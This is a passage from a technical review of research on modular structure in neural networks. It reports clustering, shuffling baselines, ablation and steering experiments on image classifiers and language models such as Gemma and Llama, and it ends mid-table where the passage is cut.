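A weight graph avoids the problems of correlation because a researcher can move one trained weight without changing any other. Filan and colleagues could therefore shuffle weights to test whether trained networks divide into groups more easily than expected by chance. They shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times per network, clustered each shuffled version into 12 groups like the original, and compared the normalised cuts, which are lower when the groups are more cleanly separated.

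Their fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 units. They measured each network twice, before and after pruning, which gradually set 90 per cent of the weights to zero. The table gives averages over five training runs:

| Dataset | Dropout | Pruned | Normalised cut | Shuffled networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | No | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | No | 9.97 | 10.30 |
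| Handwritten digits | No | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | No | 9.88 | 10.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | No | 9.70 | 10.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | Yes | 8.69 | 9.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | Yes | 8.11 | 9.13 |

Every network in the table had a lower cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions. Pruning lowered the cut of the shuffled networks almost as much as that of the real ones, so most of the drop comes from having fewer weights. Dropout, however, roughly tripled the gap between the real and shuffled values in the pruned networks. This is surprising, because dropout encourages each unit to rely on many others.

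These groups are far from separate, though. Dividing the cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, and even the lowest cut in the table gives 68 per cent. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study that has since been replaced, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

The result also depends on the architecture. Of 20 small convolutional networks trained with dropout or with no regularisation, three had a lower cut than all their shuffled versions before pruning, and none did afterwards. Larger VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 reliably had a lower cut than their shuffled versions only if they had both dropout and pruning. Of six well-known ImageNet classifiers, five had a lower cut than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and only one shuffled version had a lower cut than the sixth.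 But a difference that is very unlikely to arise by chance can still be tiny. ResNet-50 had a cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its shuffled versions, a gap of about 60 standard deviations but only 1.4 per cent.

Shuffling can also produce a strange comparison. Networks trained on handwritten digits with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero, had an average cut of 10.06 after pruning, while their shuffled versions averaged 2.72. Perhaps shuffling such sparse weights nearly disconnects some small groups, a problem described earlier. If so, failing this test is weak evidence of how the trained network is organised.

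#### Learning, memorising and dividing the work

Filan and colleagues also investigated why clusters develop. They first trained networks on 60,000 pictures of random pixels with random labels. These networks couldn't learn the labels, and their weights became no more clusterable than chance, even after 1,000 passes through the data. With only 3,000 random pictures, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and had a lower cut than every one of their shuffled versions.

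This control, which Mostafa and Mondal's study lacked, suggests that clusters develop when a network learns, whether or not there is anything sensible to learn. A clusterable weight graph is therefore evidence of training, but a network that has memorised noise can have one too.

In another experiment, each picture contained two digits side by side, and the networks had to give the last digit of their sum. They could divide this task by processing each half of the picture separately before combining the results. In the control task, both digits were the same and the network only had to name them. After pruning, the gap between real and shuffled networks was 0.72 on the sums and 0.11 on the control task. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, a much smaller difference between the two tasks.

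A related prediction failed. If networks kept different kinds of input apart, training on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines should give a lower cut than training on either alone. The cut for the mixture was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

### Testing communities against random groups

A low normalised cut shows that a network has groups, but not that the groups do anything. To test whether they do, Hod and colleagues compared each group's importance and coherence with those of random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group is important if the network loses accuracy without it, and coherent if its units respond to a shared feature of the input. A later section describes a similar control in Llama.

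They clustered each network in four ways. The edges came from either the weights or the squared Spearman correlations, and the clustering covered either the whole network or one layer at a time. The smaller networks had 16 clusters and the ImageNet networks had 32. Since clusters can span several layers, Hod and colleagues divided each one by layer, then compared every part with 19 random groups on four measures:

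- *Loss of accuracy.* They set all the weights into and out of the group to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on test pictures. This measures importance.
- *Difference between classes.* They took the largest drop for any class minus the smallest. A group that serves one class should have a large difference.
- *Response to an ideal picture.* They used gradients to create a picture that excites the whole group as much as possible, then recorded how strongly the group responded. A high score suggests that the units respond to related features.
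- *Certainty about the class.* They showed the network that picture and measured how evenly it spread its answer over the classes. A concentrated answer suggests that the group is connected to a particular class.

#### The Fisher statistic

To combine the results for many groups, Hod and colleagues rank each real group among its 19 random ones. There are 20 possible ranks, which they convert to percentiles of 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975, with low values for the most important or coherent groups. The Fisher statistic is the average of the negative logarithms:

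F = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

A real group that ranks above all 19 random groups contributes −log 0.025 = 3.69, and one that ranks below all of them contributes 0.03. If the real groups were no different from random ones, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and the average contribution would be 0.98, which is the reference value.

A high Fisher statistic doesn't mean most groups are better than random. If half of the groups ranked first and half ranked last, the statistic would be 1.86, although the average rank would be what chance predicts. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the real group's result and μ is the average for its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means the real result is about 10 per cent higher.

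#### Important groups

These are the results for loss of accuracy when the clustering covered the whole network:

| Network | Weights: Fisher | Weights: effect | Correlations: Fisher | Correlations: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 0.88 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.89 | 1.13 |
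| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.98 |

After correction for the number of tests, all ten Fisher statistics are significantly above 0.98, as are nine of the ten from clustering one layer at a time, so the clusterings contain more groups of high importance than chance would produce. But the effect measure is clearly above 1 in only five of the 20 cases, four of them for VGG-16. In the other networks, a typical group matters about as much as a random one, or less.

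Some groups may be important only because they contain every copy of a redundant unit. Removing all the copies removes the information they carry, whereas removing a random group would usually leave some copies in place. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy isn't the whole explanation, because correlations should identify copies more easily than weights do, yet the groups based on correlations were not reliably more important.

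The paper's second argument compares VGG networks trained with and without regularisation, since dropout encourages redundancy. The evidence is unusable as published because, for the networks without regularisation, the paper gives the same figures for the accuracy tests and the ideal-picture tests. At least one set must be a copying error.

#### Coherent groups that do not follow the classes

The table gives the results for the response to an ideal picture, again with clustering over the whole network:

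| Network | Weights: Fisher | Weights: effect | Correlations: Fisher | Correlations: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 | 0.87 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 | 1.04 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 | 1.06 | 1.87 | 1.05 |

Across the four clustering methods, 15 of 20 Fisher statistics are significant, but none of the small convolutional networks' results are. Most effects are modest, though on CIFAR-10 the correlation-based groups responded about twice as strongly as random groups.

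The score adds up the sizes of the units' responses, so a group of units with naturally large activations would score well even if they had nothing in common. Random groups of the same size and layer don't control for this, but random groups matched by each unit's strongest response would.

The two measures that involve classes gave much weaker results. The difference between classes was significant in only two of 20 cases, and the certainty about the class was significant in four. The effect measure for the difference between classes was below 1 in every case. Removing a real group usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random one.

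A group of units can be coherent without following the classes. Hod and colleagues trained networks to add two digits placed side by side in an image, and almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. Knowing which half a unit responds to helps explain the computation, but it doesn't connect the unit to any particular answer.

This matters for the experiment Horta and colleagues proposed, in which removing the shoe community's central units should harm recognition of sandals more than recognition of coats. Hod and colleagues' difference between classes measures almost the same effect, and their results give little reason to expect the experiment to succeed. Those results don't settle the question, because Hod and colleagues used another clustering algorithm, split their clusters by layer and left out the output units of their convolutional networks. But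 until someone runs the experiment, the class names in a community describe which output units correlate with its hidden units, and it would be premature to say that those hidden units hold the network's knowledge of the classes.

#### Weights or correlations

Hod and colleagues expected groups based on weights to be worse than groups based on correlations, because a weight graph contains no information about how the network behaves on real inputs. They found no clear difference. Loss of accuracy was significant in nine of ten cases for weights and all ten for correlations. The response to an ideal picture was significant in seven cases for weights and eight for correlations. Correlations had a large advantage on CIFAR-10 in the ideal-picture test, while weights found more important groups in VGG-16.

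These results are hard to reconcile with Horta's expectation that graph methods would find nothing meaningful in the weights. A study of communities in a co-activation graph should therefore include the weight graph as a comparison, since building it takes little compute.

### Stability across inputs and training runs

A community that passes these tests may still depend on the pictures in the sample or on the training run. Running the Louvain algorithm repeatedly on one graph can't rule out either possibility.

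The effect of the sample is fairly easy to estimate for a single edge. Masuda and colleagues' review gives a standard formula, which transforms a correlation ρ into:

z = ½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

For normally distributed data, z has a standard error of about 1/√(T − 3), where T is the number of inputs. With 10,000 pictures, a true correlation of 0.30 will usually come out between 0.28 and 0.32. With a text of 256 tokens, it will usually come out between 0.18 and 0.41, so an edge near a cut-off of 0.3 could easily appear in one text and vanish in the next. Real activations are not normally distributed, and neighbouring tokens are related, so the uncertainty for text is probably larger.

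To test whether communities are stable across inputs, a researcher can draw many random samples of the inputs, build a graph from each, and combine the community divisions in a co-assignment matrix, which records how often each pair of nodes falls in the same community. The matrix then reflects the choice of inputs as well as the randomness of the algorithm. Zheng and colleagues found that hubs can be stable across graphs of different texts, but stable hubs don't guarantee stable communities.

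Training runs are harder to compare, because unit 17 in one network has no special connection to unit 17 in another. The researcher must first match the units, for example by correlating their activations on the same pictures, and some units may have no counterpart.

Filan et al. and Hod et al. trained several networks for each of their smaller experiments, which shows that their scores are repeatable. For example, when Filan et al. divided ten pruned digit networks trained with dropout into ten clusters each, the cuts averaged 6.69 with a standard deviation of 0.04. But networks with the same score can have quite different groups, and neither study reports whether matching units are grouped together each time.

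Horta and colleagues could check part of this by retraining MobileNetV2 several times and seeing whether deer, dog and horse always form one community. They wouldn't need to match any hidden units, because the output units have the same labels in every network.

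## Testing communities by changing activations

A community can beat its random baselines and reappear in every training run even if the network never uses it. To test whether a network uses a group of units, researchers change the units' activations while the network runs and see how the output changes. They call this an intervention.

### Ablation, amplification and KL divergence

Ablation switches off a group of units, usually by setting their activations to zero, to test whether the output depends on them. Amplification raises the units' activations, often on inputs where they would normally be inactive, to test whether they can push the output in a particular direction. Horta's experiment with seven hand-picked units per clothing class was a form of amplification.

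For an image classifier, the drop in accuracy is often enough to measure the effect. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so researchers usually compare the whole distributions using KL divergence:

D(p ∥ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model, q(t) is its probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero if nothing changes and has no upper limit. For scale, suppose there are only two tokens and the intact model gives the first one a probability of 0.9:

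| First token's probability after the intervention | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 1.76 |

A high KL divergence means the prediction changed a lot, but it doesn't show how. Changing the prediction from "Beijing" to "Madrid" can give the same value as changing it to gibberish.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A group of units is necessary if removing it changes the output. It is sufficient if removing all the other units tested leaves the output unchanged. Neither property implies the other. Suppose a network outputs "sandal" whenever two units send a total signal of at least 1. Each unit is sufficient but not necessary if both send 1, and necessary but not sufficient if both send 0.5.

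*Sparse Transformer* (2026) calls the same pair completeness and faithfulness. It reports a group of 11 neurons with a faithfulness of 0.95 when the researchers zero every neuron outside the group. That model is designed to have sparse neurons, so such small groups may be harder to find in ordinary models.

Removing any large group does some damage, so necessity needs a comparison with random groups, as in Hod and colleagues' tests on image classifiers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this comparison into their definition:

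necessity = (accuracy without a random group − accuracy without the chosen group) / normal accuracy

The random group has the same size and mix of parts as the chosen group. If normal accuracy is 80 per cent, and falls to 76 per cent without the random group and 40 per cent without the chosen group, the necessity is (76 − 40)/80 = 0.45.

A group may also be necessary for a task simply because it is necessary for every task. For each of six tasks, Li and Subramani selected the most important attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the most important whole layers of neurons. Removing another task's group hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own group. The difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured importance. When they selected individual neurons instead, the groups were much more specific to their tasks.

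### What zeroing a unit can distort

Zero sounds neutral, but some units are never near zero. If a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, the later layers have learned to work with a value of about 10. Setting it to zero takes away that constant as well as the small variation that carries information about the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits the activation into two parts:

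activation = average + deviation on this input

Zero ablation removes both the average activation and the deviation from it. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average, so it removes only the deviation. The study still uses zero ablation, because the versions of mean ablation tested often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads in some way.

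The choice between zeros and averages matters more for some models than for others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 per cent of units most closely linked to each grammatical rule, once with zeros and once with averages, and compared the drops in accuracy. For five models, including Llama, the two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 or higher. For Gemma the correlation was 0.766, and for GPT-2 only 0.541. Average activations are almost exactly zero in those five models, but often not in GPT-2. Zeroing is therefore probably reasonable for the Llama study below, and riskier for GPT-2.

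Ablation can also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Suppose units a and b always have the same activation on real inputs, and a later unit computes max(0, a − b). The later unit is then always zero on those inputs. If a researcher zeroes b when both are 5, the later unit becomes 5 and may change the output through a route the network does not normally use.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such routes hidden pathways and warn that they can make an intervention seem to confirm a hypothesis. Other unnatural changes are harmless because the later layers ignore them. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produce unnatural activations, including replacing a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them.

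### Components of features in Gemma

That kind of replacement is part of the first case, a study of Gemma 2 2B by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They looked for groups of sparse autoencoder features that represent a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". They built one graph per prompt:

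1. Run a prompt that ends in "The capital city of China is", after three solved examples about other countries. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token.
2. Correlate each of these features with those in the next layer, across the tokens of the prompt. Join two features if their Pearson correlation exceeds 0.9.
3. Drop the features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large collection of text.
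4. Split what remains into connected components.

"China" is one of only about 30 tokens in the prompt. If two features are active on "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, however strong each activation is. An edge in this graph therefore often means little more than that two features are active on the same token. A "China" component could also contain features for something else about that word, such as its position as the fourth country in the list.

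Deng and colleagues then ablated each component and measured the KL divergence. Typically, two or three components had much larger effects than the rest. The feature descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public database, did not reliably show what these components represented. For example, none of the components from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. The researchers therefore chose the components for each country by examining the model's output without them. Normally, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent as the capital of China. Without the China component, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. Without the capital component, they were "the", "China" and "Beijing", all with low probabilities.

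This procedure didn't work for translations and verbs, so for those tasks the researchers merged several components to represent each word or relation. The boundaries between components in the graph therefore don't always match those between concepts.

#### Changing the answer

To steer the model from China to Nigeria, Deng and colleagues set the China features to zero and raised each Nigeria feature by a fixed share of its highest recorded activation. The attempt succeeded if the model answered a question about China with the correct answer for Nigeria. The questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the components.

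They tested three facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words into three languages, and five operations on 8 verbs, such as giving the past tense or a synonym. The model answered every question correctly without intervention. These are the success rates for steering:

| What the researchers changed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept (country, word or verb) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
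| The relation (such as capital or language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The results for country facts are impressive, and the larger Gemma 2 9B gave similar ones. They are probably a little too high, because Deng and colleagues picked the amplification strength that worked best on the same questions. The strength has to be fairly exact. Changing the country worked 87 per cent of the time at a strength of 0.05, 96 per cent at 0.1 and only 22 per cent at 0.25.

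The averages make the verb results look much better than they are. Steering towards "possess" worked 6 per cent of the time, and towards "sink" 20 per cent. When the researchers steered from "break" and "hide" to "sink" and asked for the past tense, the model answered "sought" and "slid", so the component may represent words beginning with s. Changing the relation to first letter worked 81 per cent of the time and to capitalisation 31 per cent, but changing it to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked.

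Most failures on country facts were close to the target, such as the capital of the wrong country. When the researchers tried to change the relation for a verb, most failures were irrelevant or unintelligible, which suggests that the intervention had damaged the model more generally. Ablation points the same way. Without the verb components, accuracy on country facts fell from 100 to 73 per cent, whereas removing the country components left accuracy on verbs at 100 per cent. (Some failures were at least interesting. Steering from "fish" to "run" in Spanish produced the word for "river".)

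#### A component or a single feature

Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment on country facts using only one feature for each concept and relation, the one whose ablation caused the largest KL divergence. These single features had most of the effect of the whole components. Success fell from 96 to 83 per cent for changing the country, from 93 to 83 per cent for changing the relation, and from 90 to 75 per cent for changing both.

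The paper doesn't report whether the researchers retuned the strength for single features, which might need stronger amplification. It also doesn't compare the components with other sparse features active on the same tokens, so it isn't clear how much using the correlations helps beyond selecting features active on "China".

Choosing features by their effects was probably important. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that is strongly active on the word "primary" but useless for steering. Amplifying it heavily just made the model repeat "school".

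Ablating features can also understate an effect. In a trial with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, Deng and colleagues could ablate essentially all the most active features on some prompts without changing the answer. They suspect that the part of the activation the transcoder failed to reconstruct still carried the information. Steering in this trial worked about 27 per cent of the time.

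### Communities of neurons in Llama

Shilov and colleagues work with ordinary neurons instead of learned features. This can be reasonable even though single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

Shilov and colleagues used the co-attribution graph described earlier. It was built from ten million prompts and links neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that often matter on the same prompts. They ran the Leiden algorithm on the graph at six resolutions, pooled the results and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

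They tested the communities on about ten million new prompts. On each prompt, they intervened only at the last token and only in some of the layers that contain the community's neurons. There are three tests:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
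| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

The always-on neurons are the 17 mentioned earlier that matter on a large share of all prompts. The layer test is included because some layers barely affect the prediction on some prompts. In those cases, keeping any group of the layer's neurons will preserve the prediction, so every group will look sufficient.

Sufficiency is a fairly modest claim here because the attention heads, other layers and earlier tokens all still work normally. A community that passes only has to make up for the other neurons in a few layers at one token. In the two-token example, a KL divergence of 0.2 also allows the top token's probability to fall from 0.90 to 0.62.

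For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues test every consecutive run in a community's list of layers, so the community has several chances to pass. A community with neurons in six layers has 21 such runs. The researchers count the prompt as explained if all three tests succeed on at least one run.

#### Six neurons for words after "an"

The paper's main example is a community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial", with a probability of 0.33.

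The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 per cent of them ended in "an". The community therefore rarely passes on other prompts, but it could still fail on many prompts that end in "an". To allow for this, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, four of which are always-on.

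| Neurons set to zero | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The results are strong evidence that this small group makes most of these layers' contribution to the prediction after "an". They also come close to demonstrating what the first section called recurring computation, because the researchers can name the step, show that the group performs it on new inputs, and show that the other neurons in those layers are mostly unnecessary for it.

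Removing the six neurons changed the prediction more than removing nearly all the neurons in the six layers. Perhaps the remaining neurons still promote ordinary next words, many of which begin with consonants, and nothing is left to counteract this. The removal made little difference on a small share of prompts, such as after "to give you an", where the whole phrase already makes "example" likely.

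### Redundancy within a community

None of the six neurons is necessary by itself. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community passed and tested all 64 subsets of its six neurons. They kept all other neurons in the six layers off, except the always-on ones.

| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
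| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the prediction by itself, but removing only that neuron changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues compare the community to "redundant voting", in which unequal voters can partly replace one another. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would conclude that all six were unimportant.

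*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this problem for attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads are backups that matter only when other heads are missing. The study ranked heads by how much damage their removal did, then calculated how often a true backup ranked above another head. Guessing would give 0.5. Removing heads one at a time gave 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value. Measuring each head's effect with other heads already removed gave 0.94 to 0.97.

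Redundancy also complicates experiments that remove central units. Shilov and colleagues measured redundancy by how well neurons replace one another's effects on the output, so redundant neurons may still have different activations.

Other communities are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that helps copy names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

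### How much the communities explain

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3 per cent of the held-out prompts. The share depends on how much a community has to explain:

| Requirement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least one layer, with 16 neurons or fewer | 6.7% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |

The best single resolution covered 5.7 per cent, and pooling six resolutions nearly doubled that. Using all 14 resolutions that Shilov and colleagues tried would have raised coverage only to 10.4 per cent.

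To see what the communities do, the researchers gave a language model examples of each community's effects and asked it to choose from a list of functions. They did this for 5,281 communities from one resolution:

| Function | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding back or promoting one token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
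| Vocabulary of one topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Finishing a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Copying, recall and calculation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |

Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad. Even so, most of these communities help with small, local decisions, such as completing "each other" or closing a bracket, unlike the modules for programming or creative writing in Qwen2.5. The difference may partly come from the methods, since averaging activations over a whole text favours topics, while intervening at a single token favours whatever decides that token.

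It is hard to say what happens on the other 90 per cent of prompts because the search is limited. A calculation such as "2+5=" may need some neurons to read the numbers at earlier tokens, and the method can't find those neurons. Each run of Leiden also puts a neuron in only one community, though the neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues say that failing to find a community doesn't mean none exists.

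Another possibility is that much of the computation doesn't recur in small groups. Li and Subramani listed the most important neurons for each example of a task, then looked for neurons that appeared on at least half of the lists. These shared neurons typically made up only about 4 per cent of each list. Redundancy could contribute to this low overlap, since different examples may rely on different members of the same group.

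### Activation against attribution

Shilov and colleagues' smaller trial, with one million prompts, is the most direct comparison of attribution with activation alone. Its full results are below. Coverage is again the share of prompts on which at least one community passed.

| How the researchers chose the top five neurons in each layer | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
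| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation only | 2.53% |
| Activation × gradient, with communities shuffled | 2.91% |

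#### What the shuffle preserves

For the last row, Shilov and colleagues took the attribution-based communities that had passed on at least one prompt and randomly shuffled neurons among them within each layer. This changed only which neurons were grouped together. Each community kept its size and layers, and each neuron stayed in the same number of communities.

The shuffled communities benefit from neurons that attribution had already selected, and some successes should survive the shuffle unchanged. For example, one neuron in layer 23 might explain a prompt by itself when the researchers test that layer alone. If the shuffle moves it to a community where it is again the only member in layer 23, the test is the same and the neuron passes again.

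The difference between 9.94 and 2.91 per cent is good evidence that grouping matters, and suggests that roughly seven in ten of the explained prompts depend on it. The similarity between 2.72 and 2.91 per cent is much less informative, because the two figures come from different sets of neurons. It doesn't show that co-activation groups neurons no better than chance. Testing that would require shuffling neurons among the activation-based communities, which the researchers don't report doing.

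#### What the comparison says about co-activation

The attribution score has a built-in advantage, because it estimates the effect of the same intervention that the tests use. If log p depended on a neuron's activation h in a straight line, setting h to zero would change log p by:

−h × ∂ log p / ∂h

The score is the absolute value of this quantity. The comparison isn't circular, because the tests remove whole groups on new prompts and the straight-line estimate could have been badly wrong. But a different intervention might favour a different score. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient methods that do well when researchers swap in activations from another prompt do much worse when researchers set activations to zero.

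The trial also didn't test a correlation graph like Horta and colleagues'. A neuron whose activation is always small can correlate strongly with others without ever ranking in the top five. Standardising the activations should help such neurons, but it didn't raise coverage, so activation size alone probably doesn't explain the poor result. Activation is still of some use, since adding it to the gradient raised coverage from 6.31 to 9.94 per cent.

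In theory, too, co-activation should fall short, because statistics computed from a network's activations and outputs generally can't determine the effect of an intervention, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. In the simplest example, two units always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the second. Both units have the same correlations with everything else, but only ablating the second changes the output. More inputs wouldn't help, because the two activations would never differ, whereas the gradient distinguishes the units on a single input.

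The proof applies to any statistic of this kind, so it should cover the edges and communities of a co-activation graph. However, it concerns only what activations can guarantee, and a statistic that guarantees nothing may still be a useful guide in practice.

Guo and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on four language models, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. They ablated single features and looked at the cases where the output changed. The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. A linear prediction from the activations was right in 17 to 35 per cent, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the linear method used only the last token, where many of the features are never active.

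A fairer comparison of ways to choose feature groups used up to ten features per task. For every model and task, ablating the features with the highest attribution had a larger average effect on new prompts than ablating those with the highest correlations with the output. However, a co-activation graph uses correlations between pairs of features, which this comparison did not test.

Attribution also has problems. Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods on the same tasks, and the resulting groups of neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.16. Gradients also predict the effects of small changes best. When Guo and colleagues amplified features to five times their highest recorded activation, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half its size.

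Groups found from activations alone can still have large effects. Examples include Deng and colleagues' components and the functional networks that Liu and colleagues found in GPT-2. The GPT-2 networks also passed a rough test of sufficiency. When the researchers kept only the key networks active and then added more networks step by step, performance gradually recovered. But usually only two or three of Deng and colleagues' components had much effect on a given prompt, and only four of Liu and colleagues' ten networks mattered much for sorting news. The researchers had to ablate the groups to identify them.

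## Tests on networks whose function is known

Ablation can show that a network depends on a group of units, but not what the group does. The best way to test whether graph analysis can identify the group's function is to run it on a network that researchers already understand by other means and compare the result with the known answer. On other networks, it is hard to tell a correct community from a merely plausible one.

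Few such tests exist, and they differ in how much of the answer is available beforehand:

| System | Known independently | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | What every part does | Nothing important |
| Transformer compiled from a program | Every step of the computation | Nothing important |
| Network trained to imitate three separate networks | The task has three independent parts | Which hidden units handle which part |
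| Network trained to add two digits in one picture | The two digits are independent | Whether the network processes them separately |
| Language model with known copying heads | What a few attention heads do | What most of the others do |
| Policy checked by formal verification | How it behaves in every state it can reach | How the network produces that behaviour |

### Three networks trained as one

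Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, built a task with three independent parts. They made three small networks with random weights, each with two hidden layers and 15 units per layer, and deleted every weight between −1 and 1. Together, the three networks turn 45 random inputs into 45 outputs, and the inputs of one never affect the outputs of another. A single network, trained on 5,000 examples with an L1 penalty, then learned to reproduce all 45 outputs.

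The researchers looked for communities in the weight graph of the trained network, one layer at a time. Units in the same layer have no weights between them, so the usual definition of a community doesn't work here. Instead, two units belong together if they connect to the same units in the layers before and after:

1. Count a weight of 0.3 or more as a positive connection and a weight of −0.3 or less as a negative one. Ignore the rest.
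2. Assume that each community has its own probability of a positive or negative connection to each unit in the neighbouring layers.
3. Estimate these probabilities from the current communities, then the communities from the probabilities, and repeat 200 times.
4. Do this from 300 starting points and keep the most likely result.

To find out what a community responds to, Watanabe and colleagues replaced one input at a time with its average and measured how much the community's activations changed. To find out what it affects, they replaced the community's activations with their averages and measured the change in each output:

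effect on output j = √(average of (normal output − output after replacement)²)

In every layer, the three communities matched the three original networks. Each community responded to one network's inputs and affected that network's outputs.

This was an easy test, though. The researchers told the algorithm to look for three communities, and if training had separated the parts completely, a search for connected components would have found them too. The paper gives no recovery score. The network develops its own hidden units during training, so only the inputs and outputs have true labels, and the hidden communities can only be judged by their effects.

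A co-activation graph would probably pass as well, because the inputs are independent random numbers, so units that handle different parts have a true correlation of zero. With 5,000 examples, the measured correlation would rarely exceed 0.03. Real inputs are seldom independent, as the pictures of shirts and coats showed.

### Simple diagrams

Watanabe and colleagues also trained a network to recognise ten diagrams, such as a heart, an arrow and a face, in 20-by-20-pixel images. They drew each diagram by joining a few points with lines and moved the points slightly at random. They know which strokes make up each class, but not how the network should combine the pixels.

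They divided every layer into ten communities. In the output layer, each community corresponded to one class, but dividing that layer's ten units into ten communities could hardly give any other result. The same applies to a network with three output units and three communities that predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot.

The communities of pixels are more informative. One consisted of pixels around the edge of the picture, and the network made little use of it. Another contained pixels at the centre, and the network used it mainly for the cross, the ribbon and the face. The cross and the ribbon have an X at the centre, while the face is blank there. This is a plausible explanation for why the network used the central pixels for those three images, but it is too flexible, because both ink and the absence of ink count as a match. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that their method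 shows which pixels a community uses but not how it uses them.

The strokes allow a stricter check. Four of the diagrams consist of the same three pairs of lines:

| Diagram | Both diagonals | Top and bottom sides | Left and right sides |
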